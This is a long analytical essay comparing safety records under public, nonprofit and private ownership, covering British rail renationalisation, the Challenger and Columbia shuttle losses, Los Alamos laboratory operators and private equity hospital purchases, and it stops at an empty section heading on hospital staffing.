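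Fatal accidents still happened after Network Rail brought maintenance in-house. The fatal derailment at Grayrigg in 2007 followed an inspection that Network Rail's own staff had missed. In 2020 three people died at Carmont in Scotland when a train hit debris that heavy rain had washed onto the track. A contractor had built the drain there incorrectly, and Network Rail hadn't made sure that the work matched the design. Network Rail, though publicly owned, had much the same weakness as the private track owner at Hatfield, which also didn't know what its contractor had done.

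### Britain's return to public ownership

Britain is now reversing the sale of its train operators. Full Fact's *Has the government brought the railways into public ownership?* (2025) lists six companies taken over under a 2024 law, starting with South Western Railway in May 2025. Four others were already publicly owned. The Department for Transport's *Transfer of Chiltern Railways' services into public ownership* (2026) reports that 10 of the 14 operators under contract to the British government were publicly owned by October 2026, and that the other four are due to follow by the end of 2027.

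A bill still before Parliament in November 2026 would go further and create Great British Railways, a public body to manage the track and run most passenger trains. *The Railways Bill* (2026), by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that the regulator would lose some of its economic powers over the new body but keep its existing safety powers. British Rail was split up and sold at the same time, and the government now plans to reverse both changes.

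There is very little safety evidence so far. In *Full steam ahead for Great British Railways as first branded train unveiled* (2026), the Department for Transport says that its public operators are more punctual and cancel fewer trains than the private ones awaiting transfer, but it makes no such claim about accidents. The safety regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, warns in its annual report for 2025–26 that the transfers make clear accountability more important, and it singles out speeding trains and rising deaths at level crossings.

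Public owners can run short of money too. Railway-News' *ORR calls for safety focus as rail industry undergoes reform* reports that the regulator thinks financial pressure has already affected Network Rail's replacement of old equipment. If the American experience of the 1960s is a guide, the effects of deferring such work could take years to appear in accident figures.

The most recent fatal collision with a published investigation involved no private operator. In October 2024, two trains run by Transport for Wales, which is owned by the Welsh government, collided head-on at Talerddig on Network Rail's track, and a passenger died. The *Annual Report for 2025* from RAIB, the government's rail accident investigators, explains that one train failed to stop in a passing loop and ran onto the single line beyond it. The rails were slippery, the equipment that drops sand to improve grip wasn't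 working, and the train had approached too fast for those conditions.

RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25* notes that Carmont and Talerddig were the first fatal train accidents since Grayrigg. They don't show that public ownership has made the railway more dangerous. Evans estimated the risk in 2019 at 0.17 fatal train accidents a year, and at that rate the chance of two or more in five years is about one in five. The same rate implies only one fatal train accident every six years or so, so nobody will be able to judge quickly how the government's reform has affected the risk.

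Researchers could learn more from minor events, such as signals passed at danger. The operators are moving into public ownership one at a time, mostly as their contracts allow, while the track owner and the safety regulator stay the same for all of them. Unlike the break-up of British Rail, this suits a difference-in-differences study. But by the end of 2027 the government expects to have no private operators left under contract to compare with the public ones.

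## The space shuttle and other government-run systems

Perrow blamed competition and privatisation for much of the pressure to run dangerous systems too hard. The space shuttle is a good test of whether that pressure goes away when the owner isn't trying to make a profit. NASA, a US government agency, owned the shuttles, set the schedule and decided when to launch. It still lost two crews to faults that its engineers had known about for years.

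The shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, and Columbia disintegrated on its way back to Earth in February 2003. Each accident killed all seven people on board. That is one loss per 68 flights, although with only two accidents the true risk could have been anywhere from about one in 560 to one in 19. Before Challenger, NASA managers put the risk at one in 100,000.

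### The seals on Challenger's boosters

NASA owned the shuttle, but private companies built most of it. Morton Thiokol made the two solid-fuel boosters from stacked steel segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the hot gas inside, and the second was a backup for the first.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced the accident to the design of a joint in the shuttle's boosters. NASA had chosen Thiokol to build the boosters in 1973 mainly because it was cheapest, although NASA's evaluators ranked it last of the four bidders on design and development. A test in 1977 showed that the joint opened under pressure when it should have tightened. Thiokol didn't think this would cause significant problems. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable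 and warned of a catastrophic failure, but nobody changed it.

Hot gas first damaged a ring in flight in November 1981. A year later NASA accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint had opened, which meant that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so in March 1983 a senior official signed a waiver, less than a week before the next launch. Two other officials told the commission that the purpose was to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed the waiver denied it.

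After more damage in 1984, Thiokol calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test suggested that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA kept flying with this margin of about 5%. In April 1985, a ring in one of the nozzle joints lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, so only the second ring held back the gas. The booster manager at Marshall, Lawrence Mulloy, responded with a "launch constraint", which was supposed to make NASA resolve the problem before flying again. He waived it for each of the next six flights. Challenger flew without a recorded waiver because staff had mistakenly entered the problem as closed.

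One safety check was making the damage worse. To test the seals, technicians forced air into the joints, which blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. As they raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints in two steps, the share of flights with ring problems there rose from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Thiokol and NASA knew the test could do this but wanted to be sure that the rings sealed.

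The night before Challenger's last launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C). The forecast was far colder, and the O-rings were at about 31°F (-1°C) when Challenger took off. Managers at NASA's Marshall center objected to the advice, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers did this to accommodate a major customer. So a profit motive was involved, but it favored launching because the customer, a government agency, wanted to launch.

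The managers had also misread the data by comparing only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear link to temperature. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four launches at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the seven flights with damage would include all four of the coldest only about 0.3% of the time.

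### Why NASA didn't stop flying

NASA had promised far more shuttle flights than it could deliver. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, NASA originally planned up to 60 a year and had reduced this to 24 before the Challenger accident. It flew nine in 1985 and scheduled 15 for 1986. The Rogers Commission found that even the nine had strained the system. Spare parts were short, crews were getting less time to train, and many contract workers at the launch site had worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the accident, worker fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen from another shuttle, minutes before its planned launch.

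Some of this pressure was commercial, even though NASA made no profit. It sold launches to satellite companies and had promised to fly their satellites on time. The White House had also made the shuttle the main launcher for government satellites, so a long halt would have disrupted military and civilian plans. After the accident, NASA took 32 months to redesign the boosters and fly again.

The Challenger accident cost the country $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. At a rate of one loss in 68 flights, the expected cost was about $180 million per flight, not counting the lives lost. This gave the government a strong reason to stop and fix the joint. But the managers responsible for the schedule, like a minister with only a few years in office, had more to fear from a delay than from the risk of an accident.

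### Vaughan's account

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions for years and argued that NASA's managers mostly followed the agency's procedures and believed the joint was safe enough. She rejected the explanation that they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. When a flight came back with a damaged ring, engineers analysed the damage, found a reason to think the joint still had a safety margin, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises it as a gradual process in which people redefine an anomaly as normal.

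Vaughan's second idea, "structural secrecy", is that information gets lost between the layers of a large organisation even if nobody hides it. After a launch in January 1985, the coldest before Challenger's, engineers wrote an 18-page analysis that named low temperature as a concern. By the time it reached NASA's top-level review, it was a single chart that didn't mention temperature. The officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know that Thiokol's engineers had opposed it.

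This explains a lot, but not everyone at Thiokol had come to see the damage as normal. Some engineers understood the danger, and the people above them had reasons not to act on it. Six months before the accident, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing that a failure could kill the crew. Another engineer began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" A third told the commission why he had proposed closing the O-ring problem before it was solved: "Because I was asked to do it."

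If Vaughan is right, removing the profit motive does little to prevent this kind of accident, because the managers weren't trying to make money. An owner with more time could still have stopped to fix the joint before the damage started to look normal. Each successful flight also made the risk seem smaller than the evidence justified. NASA completed its first 24 shuttle flights without a loss, but it would have had a 38% chance of doing so even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of being fatal.

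### Columbia

After Challenger, NASA redesigned the joint and set up a safety office at its headquarters, but didn't give the office the direct authority that the Rogers Commission had recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that by the time of Columbia's last flight the old problems had returned, including schedule pressure and too little concern about unexpected faults.

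This time the fault was in the foam that insulated the shuttle's external fuel tank. Pieces of foam often broke off during launch and hit the shuttle, although the original requirements didn't allow this. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance issue. In October 2002 a large piece struck one of the boosters, and NASA kept flying without fixing the problem. In January 2003 another large piece from the same part of the tank broke open the front edge of Columbia's left wing, which let in hot gas when the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere.

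Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was still in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. NASA also declined a Defense Department offer of spy satellite images, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, a Space.com news article.

The board also blamed the way successive governments had funded the shuttle. The shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, and NASA repeatedly took money from it to cover overruns on the International Space Station. Nobody knew how long the shuttle would keep flying, so officials put off safety upgrades. Hausman feared that owners of reactors about to close would do the same. NASA had also committed to delivering Node 2, a section of the station, by a fixed date that the board considered artificial. A long halt to investigate the foam would have put that date at risk.

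In 2001 a NASA official testified that the shuttle's risk had fallen by more than a factor of five. The shuttle made 87 successful flights in a row between the loss of Challenger and Columbia's last flight. But at a constant risk of one loss in 68 flights, a run of 87 successes would happen about 27% of the time, so the record was weak evidence that the shuttle had become safer.

The board's conclusions agree closely with Vaughan's theory, but they aren't independent confirmation of it, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter that compares the two accidents.

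### Handing operations to United Space Alliance

From October 1996 a private company, United Space Alliance, ran much of the shuttle's daily work. Government Executive's *Columbia investigators focus on NASA contracting* (2003) reports that Lockheed and Boeing owned the company at the time of the Columbia accident. United Space Alliance's staff prepared the shuttles for launch and did much of the flight planning and control. NASA still owned the shuttles and made the final decision to launch, so this arrangement changed who operated the shuttles more than who owned them.

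The board criticised this policy mainly for its effect on NASA. To save money, NASA had cut its workforce and outsourced many responsibilities, including safety oversight, and it was considering full privatisation. The cuts and outsourcing left fewer government engineers who knew the shuttle well enough to challenge a contractor or a manager. In a report by the journalist Graham Warwick, the board's chairman, Hal Gehman, described the organisational cause of the accident as NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances". Railtrack had a similar weakness before the Hatfield crash.

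However, the board didn't conclude that United Space Alliance caused the accident, and none of its 29 recommendations was to end the contract. It wanted an independent technical authority that would control waivers and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The contract's direct role was probably small, because the fuel tank came under a separate contract and NASA managers ran the meetings where the foam strike was dismissed.

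Replacing a contractor can itself be disruptive. At the start of 1986, when NASA was trying to fly more often than ever, it moved the contract staff at its Houston centre to a single company, and many experienced people chose not to transfer. The Rogers Commission noted that the workforce would not have been back to full capacity until that summer.

The accident record can't show whether the 1996 contract made the shuttle safer or more dangerous. One shuttle was lost in the 79 flights before the contract and one in the 56 flights after it. The loss rate rose from 1.3% to 1.8%, but even if the risk had stayed the same, two losses would most likely have been split one to each period. The 95% confidence interval for the risk after the contract runs from less than a fiftieth of the earlier risk to more than a hundred times it.

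More flights would have added evidence only slowly. Researchers would need about 1,500 flights under each arrangement to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk from 1.5% to 3%. At six flights a year, that would take 250 years before the contract and another 250 after it. Budget cuts during the same period would still make the comparison hard to interpret.

### Do public operators follow the rules?

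There are enough ordinary public facilities to compare them statistically with private ones. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) compared public and private facilities regulated under two American environmental laws. For the Clean Air Act, they used records on 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they used records from 2010 to 2013 on 4,277 water utilities, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and about 89% of the utilities. They controlled for differences such as size, location, past violations and local poverty.

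| | Public compared with private | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: any air violation | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority air violation | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more | Yes |
| Air violators: any punitive measure | 1% less likely | No |
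| Air violators: a fine | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Water violators: formal enforcement | 3 percentage points less likely | No |

The differences in air violations between public and private facilities are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a typical year, and about 5% had a high-priority violation. Public ownership added about one percentage point to each figure. When Konisky and Teodoro included every large type of facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

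The differences between public and private water utilities may be larger than the table suggests. Konisky and Teodoro divided the gap their model predicts for Colorado, a typical state, by the national average, but the model's coefficients imply that a public utility has about 60% more health violations and 70% more monitoring violations than a similar private one in the same state. In an earlier study, Wallsten and Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference to water systems' compliance, although Konisky and Teodoro say that study's detailed results are broadly consistent with theirs.

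The evidence on punishment is weaker, because only the difference in fines is clearly larger than chance would produce. Konisky and Teodoro also treat the water result as support for their argument because they had data on nearly every utility, but chance still affects which violators a regulator pursues, even when the data are complete.

### Why governments are hard to punish

Fines deter companies because they reduce profits. When a regulator fines a city's water utility, the residents whom the regulator is trying to protect pay through their bills or taxes. The regulator can't easily close the utility either, because residents need water. Konisky and Teodoro point out that the Environmental Protection Agency, which enforces both laws, could hardly put the US Navy out of business.

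Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority lost in court when its Tellico Dam conflicted with the Endangered Species Act, so it went to Congress and won an exemption. Regulators have less reason to act against a public body if they expect to lose that kind of fight. Compliance can also be harder for public managers, because they may need politicians to approve higher prices or new spending, while private firms can often pass the cost on to customers. Some of the extra violations may therefore come from a lack of money.

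These findings concern rule violations rather than accidents. Most monitoring violations happen when staff miss a water sample or file a report late. Konisky and Teodoro consider them a good sign of how well managers do their job, but these violations usually don't make anyone sick. Health violations are closer to harm, though they also depend on how clean the river or well was before treatment. None of the four measures counts explosions, deaths or near misses.

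Safety oversight was weaker still at NASA, because no outside regulator could stop a shuttle launch. NASA itself decided whether the flights it wanted to make were safe, much as the Soviet state had overseen its own reactors at Chernobyl.

### Can public ownership still be safer?

The shuttle shows that production pressure can come from sources other than profit. NASA's deadlines came from presidents, Congress, satellite customers and its own promises, and they affected managers much as a sales target would. The environmental data are also hard to reconcile with the claim that public operators are generally more careful.

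Defenders of public ownership can reply that the government made NASA behave like a business. It told NASA to sell launches, cut costs and hand work to contractors, and it reduced the shuttle's budget without reducing its workload. On this view, a public operator with secure funding and no fixed delivery dates would have grounded the shuttle and fixed the joint. They can also point out that no private company was flying people into orbit in those years, so nobody knows whether one would have done better. The Columbia board stressed that spaceflight was still experimental and far riskier than air travel.

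This is a good reply, but it supports the case for secure funding and flexible deadlines more than the case for public ownership. Private American railways also neglected their track when they ran short of money. The politicians who control a public operator can always cut its budget or set a new deadline. NASA got money and new safety rules after Challenger, but within 17 years its managers were again flying the shuttle with a fault they knew about.

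A public operator therefore needs a regulator that can do more than fine it. The power to stop operations would probably have mattered most at NASA. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), Konisky suggests stronger incentives and more help with compliance for ordinary public facilities, and says that privatisation is "not the only solution".

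## Los Alamos under university, corporate and nonprofit operators

The US government has owned Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico since 1943, when it set up the site to design the first atomic bombs. A university, a for-profit partnership and a nonprofit group have each run it. NASA's 1996 shuttle contract likewise changed the operator without changing the owner.

| Operator | Period | Members | Fee |
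|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 1943 to May 2006 | The university alone | Fixed, $5.8 million for the last eight months |
| Los Alamos National Security (LANS) | June 2006 to October 2018 | The university, Bechtel and two other engineering companies | Tied to performance, up to $63 million in 2014 |
| Triad National Security | Since November 2018 | The university, Texas A&M University and Battelle, a research nonprofit | Tied to performance |

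The three operators differed less than the table suggests, because the University of California was part of all three. The LANS executive committee had three members from the university and three from Bechtel, according to a safety review by the Department of Energy (2017), the government department that owns the site. For-profit companies such as Fluor also support Triad, according to the award notice from NNSA (2018), the department's nuclear weapons agency. A later review by the Department of Energy (2022) found that Triad recruited many LANS managers for its bid and made no wholesale changes to worker safety policies. Even if the operator's legal form matters for safety, these contract changes might reveal only a small part of the effect.

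### How the fee was meant to buy safety

NNSA opened the contract to competition in 2003, partly to fix what the Department of Energy (2012) calls longstanding safety and security problems. The university's fixed fee was about $8.7 million a year. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Feds pick Bechtel/California team to run Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) reports that bidders for the new contract could propose a maximum fee between $53 million and almost $80 million. The winner would get a seven-year contract and could earn up to 13 more years by performing well.

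Under contracts of this type, the government reimburses the operator's costs and pays the fee on top. LANS therefore couldn't simply keep the money saved by dropping a precaution, as the contractor in the incomplete-contracts argument can. Its profit depended on how well NNSA thought it had performed. NNSA's *FY 2008 Performance Evaluation Plan* (2007) set out that year's measures, which NNSA and LANS had negotiated. LANS earned nearly 88% of its incentive fee for 2008 and a one-year extension, according to Bechtel (2008).

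After the 2014 radiation release, NNSA cut LANS's fee to $6.25 million of a possible $63 million, according to *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. NNSA later ended the contract early because of safety and management failures, although options could have extended it into 2026, according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor.

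A large penalty may be a weak incentive if the accident is unlikely. Suppose LANS could earn $5 million for meeting a deadline, and rushing to meet it added one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would cost it $57 million in fees. The expected loss is $570,000, so LANS would gain by rushing. If the accident would also cost LANS eight more years of fees at $50 million a year, the expected loss rises to about $4.6 million, which nearly cancels the gain. The chance of keeping the contract was therefore probably a stronger reason to be careful than any single year's fee.

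Triad is a nonprofit but has similar incentives. ProPublica, a news organisation that publishes federal contract records, lists Triad's contract as "cost plus award fee". The contract runs for five years, with up to five one-year extensions that depend on performance, according to Physics Today's *UC hangs on to the Los Alamos contract* (2018).

### Accidents and stoppages under each operator

In 2003, during the university's last years as operator, two workers received radiation doses of 10.2 and 8.1 rem, above the limit of 5 rem a year (Los Alamos National Laboratory, *SWEIS Yearbook 2005*, 2006). On 16 July 2004 the laboratory's director suspended most work after a laser injured a student's eye and two disks of classified data appeared to be missing. The disks turned out never to have existed. Nonessential medium- and high-risk work stopped for most of the rest of the year.

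Under LANS, the director paused work at the plutonium facility in June 2013 because of weak controls against criticality, an accidental nuclear chain reaction that can start when too much plutonium is too close together. Two years earlier, technicians had put eight plutonium rods side by side to photograph them. The facility took years to return to full operation. ExchangeMonitor's *LANL's Nuclear Criticality Safety Program Falls Short of DOE Expectations* (2017) reported that the criticality safety programme still did not meet federal requirements in 2016.

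These stoppages are ambiguous evidence about the operators because they show both that something was wrong and that a director was willing to halt work. NASA's managers failed to do that before the Challenger accident.

The worst accident under LANS happened at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a government repository elsewhere in New Mexico. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst underground there and released radioactive material. Workers had packed nitrate salts in the drum with a wheat-based cat litter, and the mixture heated up until the drum failed. Chemists know that nitrates react with organic material, so this was a component failure accident, not a system accident. There was also production pressure, because the government had agreed with the state to remove the waste from Los Alamos by June 2014. The repository stopped accepting waste for about three years.

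Triad has had no accident on that scale but many smaller ones. In June 2020 a worker needed treatment after a breach in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which staff handle plutonium through built-in gloves. New Mexico Political Report describes at least 20 glove failures and floods over a five-year period that ended under Triad. Federal investigators issued notices about a serious handling injury and low-oxygen exposures in 2020 and 2021, and about a live-fire near miss in 2022.

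The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that advises the department but can't order changes, keeps inspectors at the site. In late 2025 a container of plutonium suddenly lost pressure while workers were cutting it open. The board's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending February 13, 2026* (2026) reports that workers later found plutonium fragments underneath the cutting tool. In April 2026 a torn waste bag spread contamination along a corridor. In May workers blocked a ventilation duct without telling the operations centre, which violated the facility's safety requirements. On 15 June a glovebox caught fire during a furnace test with non-nuclear material, according to Nuclear Newswire's *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026).

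LANS had one accident like the 2014 release in about 12 years. If Triad's risk were the same, it would still have about a 52% chance of getting through its first eight years without one, so the 2014 release doesn't show that a nonprofit operator is safer.

### Injury rates

The best yearly figures are for recordable injuries and illnesses, which generally need more than first aid. The rate is the number of cases per 200,000 hours worked, which is about a year's work for 100 full-time workers. A rate of 1.5 therefore means roughly 1.5 cases per 100 full-time workers that year.

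This table covers the operators' own employees. The university's figures are simple averages of its yearly rates, and the other operators' figures are calculated from total cases and hours.

| Years | Operator | All recordable cases | Cases with days away, restricted work or a job transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2002 | University | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| 2003–2005 | University | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 2008–2010 | LANS | 1.70 | 0.61 |
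| 2014–2016 | LANS | 1.24 | 0.28 |
| 2019–2021 | Triad | 1.60 | 0.78 |

The for-profit operator, LANS, appears to have done best. Triad had 504 cases in 63 million hours, compared with 319 in 51 million for LANS in 2014–2016, and chance is unlikely to explain the increase. Triad's figures include 45 cases of COVID-19. Without them, its overall rate would be 1.46 cases per 200,000 hours, still 17% above LANS's, and its rate for the more serious cases would still be at least twice LANS's.

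But the figures cover different groups of workers. A separate company did the maintenance until LANS took it in-house in December 2008, so the university's figures leave out many of the people who did risky manual work. Including subcontractors, which is possible for some years, gives rates of 2.65 for the university in 2003–2005, 1.88 for LANS in 2008–2010 and 1.65 for Triad.

Reporting may also have changed. In 2011 managers and workers told the Department of Energy that injury rates had risen in some divisions because people had become more willing to report minor injuries. Counts for the same year also differ between sources. For 2008, the department counted 123 cases at LANS, while ORISE, a research institute that monitors the health of the department's workers, counted 105 at the laboratory.

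The table also leaves out the years immediately around both changes of operator, so it can't show whether injuries changed at either handover or were already rising or falling. ORISE's count of recordable cases fell from 217 in 2004 to 105 in 2008. ORISE links this drop to the laboratory's preparation for a federal safety award, but notes that rates also fell at most of the other sites it monitors.

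Comparing Los Alamos with the whole Department of Energy helps separate the operator's effect from this general trend. The department's averages come from its *DOE and Contractor Injury and Illness* (2006) and *CAIRS Fiscal Year 2025 In Review* (2025), its Office of Legacy Management's *OSHA Total Recordable Injury/Illness Case Rate* (2019), and the trade magazine ISHN.

| Year | Operator | Los Alamos rate | Department average | Los Alamos compared with the average |
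|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | University | 1.97 | 2.5 | 21% lower |
| 2003 | University | 2.30 | 1.8 | 28% higher |
| 2016 | LANS (own staff only) | 1.29 | 0.8 (in 2017) | 61% higher |
| 2021 | Triad | 1.93 | 1.02 | 90% higher |

The laboratory's rate fell by 44% between 2003 and 2016, while the department's fell by 56% between 2003 and 2017. On these figures, LANS's improvement was no better than the department's. But the result depends on the starting year, as the laboratory's rate fell by 54% when measured from 2005, the university's last full year. NNSA replaced both the university and LANS after bad periods, so some recovery was likely under any operator.

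The department's reviewers also compared the laboratory with a mix of private research, waste and support firms. The laboratory's rate was about 37% below the average for those firms under both LANS in 2014–2016 and Triad in 2019–2021. That average had also risen between the two periods, presumably because of the pandemic. Triad therefore looks clearly worse than LANS when compared with the rest of the department, but about equal when compared with private industry.

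### Why injury rates are a poor guide to nuclear safety

In October 2014 the laboratory announced that it had received "Star" status, the department's highest award for worker safety. The drum had burst eight months earlier, and the plutonium facility was still recovering from its pause. About two months after the announcement, NNSA cut LANS's fee by 90%. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the award mostly concerned injuries to workers. In 2025, slips, trips and falls accounted for 27% of recordable cases, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Injuries at Los Alamos continue to decline* (2026). An operator can reduce such injuries without making a criticality accident or a bursting drum any less likely.

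Operators' reports of abnormal events, or "occurrences", would be a better measure. LANS filed over 300 in about three years, or slightly more than one a year for every 100 workers. Most involved breaches of nuclear safety requirements or possible gaps in the safety analysis. To compare operators, researchers would need the same count for the university and Triad, under the same reporting rules. *Performance Analysis of Occurrences January 1, 2011-December 31, 2011* calculated occurrence rates for federal sites, so the method exists. Without comparable rates for all three operators, nobody can tell whether the nuclear risk at Los Alamos rose or fell when the operator changed.

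### More plutonium work in old buildings

The work has also become more dangerous. NNSA chose Los Alamos as one of two sites to make plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. In 2025 Triad began moving the plutonium facility to round-the-clock operation to make them, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Los Alamos plutonium facility moves into 24/7 operations, DNFSB reports* (2025). Much of the facility was idle for years under LANS, which left fewer chances for an accident.

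Radiation doses vary with workload. In 2005, under the university, the combined dose of all the laboratory's workers was 156 person-rem. *SWEIS Yearbook 2014* (Wright 2016) records 95.5 person-rem in 2014, when much of the plutonium work was on hold. ORISE's *2024 Summary* attributes 114 person-rem to neutron radiation alone in 2020. Ranking the operators by total dose would therefore make LANS look better because it couldn't run a facility safely.

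The workforce grew from about 9,000 to almost 15,000 in the five years to 2022. Department of Energy reviewers found people sharing crowded offices and parking illegally because there was too little space. They worried that this taught workers to follow rules only when convenient, much like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. They also found that the worker safety teams set up under LANS had lost momentum, partly because Triad promoted its own safety programme instead, as a new operator of any legal form could do.

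The owner is responsible for some of the remaining danger. The plutonium facility opened in 1978, and in 2025 the Safety Board found that inconsistent funding had helped delay many of its safety upgrades. *LANL Prioritizes Plutonium "Pit" Bomb Core Production Over Safety*, by the campaign group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, quotes the finding. Congress and the department decide how much to spend on these upgrades and how many pits to make. A new operator can manage the building better but can't pay for new safety systems out of its fee.

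Oversight has weakened as production has grown. The Safety Board is meant to have five members but had only one after October 2025 (Shetty, 2025, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*). In 2026 the board complained that officials were restricting its access to nuclear sites. If its inspectors see less, they will report fewer incidents, and Triad's record could appear to improve even if the laboratory became more dangerous.

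## Hospitals under nonprofit, for-profit and private equity owners

The space shuttle and Los Alamos had too few serious accidents for anyone to compare their operators with much confidence. Hospitals offer far more data. In the United States, governments, nonprofits and for-profit companies all run hospitals, and Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, has records of millions of admissions.

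Hospitals also have some of the properties that worried Perrow. A summary of his book by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality says that many health care organisations would count as complex, but only hospitals would also count as tightly coupled. But most of the harms that researchers count in hospitals, such as falls and infections, are component failures. The data can therefore show whether preventable accidents differ by type of owner, but they don't test normal accident theory.

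### Private equity purchases

A private equity firm raises money from investors, buys companies and aims to sell them at a profit. Such firms have bought more than 200 American acute care hospitals. Kannan, Bruch and Song note in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes* (2023) that the hospital typically takes on debt as part of the purchase, and that the firm often sells it within three to seven years.

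Kannan and colleagues compared 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought between 2010 and 2017 with 259 similar hospitals that the firms didn't buy. They used Medicare records of 662,095 admissions to the first group and 4,160,720 to the second. Their difference-in-differences analysis covered up to three years before and three years after each purchase.

Their main measure was the number of "hospital-acquired conditions". These are harms that a patient didn't have on arrival and that Medicare considers preventable, such as falls, severe bedsores and certain infections.

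| | Change relative to comparison hospitals (95% confidence interval) | Relative change | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hospital-acquired conditions, per 10,000 admissions | +4.6 (2.0 to 7.2) | +25% | Yes |
| Falls, per 10,000 admissions | +1.9 (0.3 to 3.4) | +27% | Yes |
| Central line infections, per 10,000 admissions | +1.5 (0.4 to 2.6) | +38% | Yes |
| Surgical site infections, per 10,000 relevant operations | +16.0 (−2.3 to 34.2) | +148% | No |
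| Deaths in hospital, percentage points | −0.2 (−0.3 to −0.1) | −5% | Yes |
| Deaths by 30 days after discharge, percentage points | −0.1 (−0.3 to 0) | | No |

Germs can enter the blood through a central line, a tube placed in a large vein. The purchased hospitals placed 16% fewer central lines after the sale, so the 37.7% rise in infections understates the increase per line. If the records count the lines accurately, infections per line rose by about 64% (1.377 ÷ 0.838 = 1.64). Some of that increase could be because the patients who still received lines were sicker.

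The absolute increase was small. The average purchased hospital contributed about 13,000 Medicare admissions over up to six years, so its hospital-acquired conditions rose from roughly four a year to five, a change that nobody at a single hospital could distinguish from chance.

### Could the patients or the records have changed?

Kannan and colleagues matched each purchased hospital with up to eight others that had the same type of ownership before the sale, teaching status and region, and were as close as possible in size. The analysis adjusted for each hospital's usual performance, national changes from year to year, and patients' age, sex, race, other illnesses and broad reason for admission. Before the sales, hospital-acquired conditions followed similar trends in the two groups, so a lasting difference between the hospitals can't explain the result.

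Something else that changed around the time of the sale could still explain the findings. Private equity firms choose which hospitals to buy, and the study didn't match hospitals on their finances. If some hospitals were for sale because they were running out of money, their care might have deteriorated under any owner. Kannan and colleagues acknowledge that the firms may have chosen hospitals for unobserved reasons and say that their findings don't imply causation.

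A change in patients is a less convincing explanation. After the sales, the purchased hospitals' patients were slightly younger relative to the comparison group, and fewer also qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health* (Jiao, 2025) found a similar shift in maternity care after 66 private equity purchases, with the hospitals' share of Medicaid births falling by 12%. Younger and better-off patients should have fewer falls and infections, so this shift probably hid some of the harm.

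A change in record-keeping is harder to rule out. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, the records at purchased hospitals listed more serious illnesses after the sale, although the patients were younger. Kannan and colleagues suspect that the new owners recorded diagnoses more thoroughly, which can bring in more money. Staff who write down every illness might also write down more falls. But a hospital can't raise its payment by reporting a hospital-acquired condition such as a fall, and Medicare pays less to hospitals that have too many, so an owner who recorded diagnoses for profit would have had reason to leave these conditions out. Zirui Song, one of the researchers, told The Hospitalist, a medical newspaper, that measures of hospital-acquired conditions are less susceptible to coding changes.

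The fall in deaths at purchased hospitals may have little to do with better care. These hospitals transferred 12% more patients to other acute care hospitals, and 36% more patients with sepsis. When a dying patient is transferred, the first hospital no longer records the death. Deaths within 30 days after discharge include those that happen elsewhere, and on this measure the difference was no longer significant. The purchased hospitals also had lower 30-day death rates than the comparison hospitals before the sale, and this gap narrowed afterwards.

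The mortality results also depend on the statistical model. For sepsis patients, the estimated change in hospital deaths was 0.04 percentage points in the main model and 0.61 in an alternative. An earlier paper, *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions* (Cerullo, Yang and colleagues, 2022), found mixed results, including fewer deaths among heart attack patients at private equity hospitals. Kannan and colleagues think those hospitals may have been treating lower-risk patients.

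### Staffing cuts and emergency deaths

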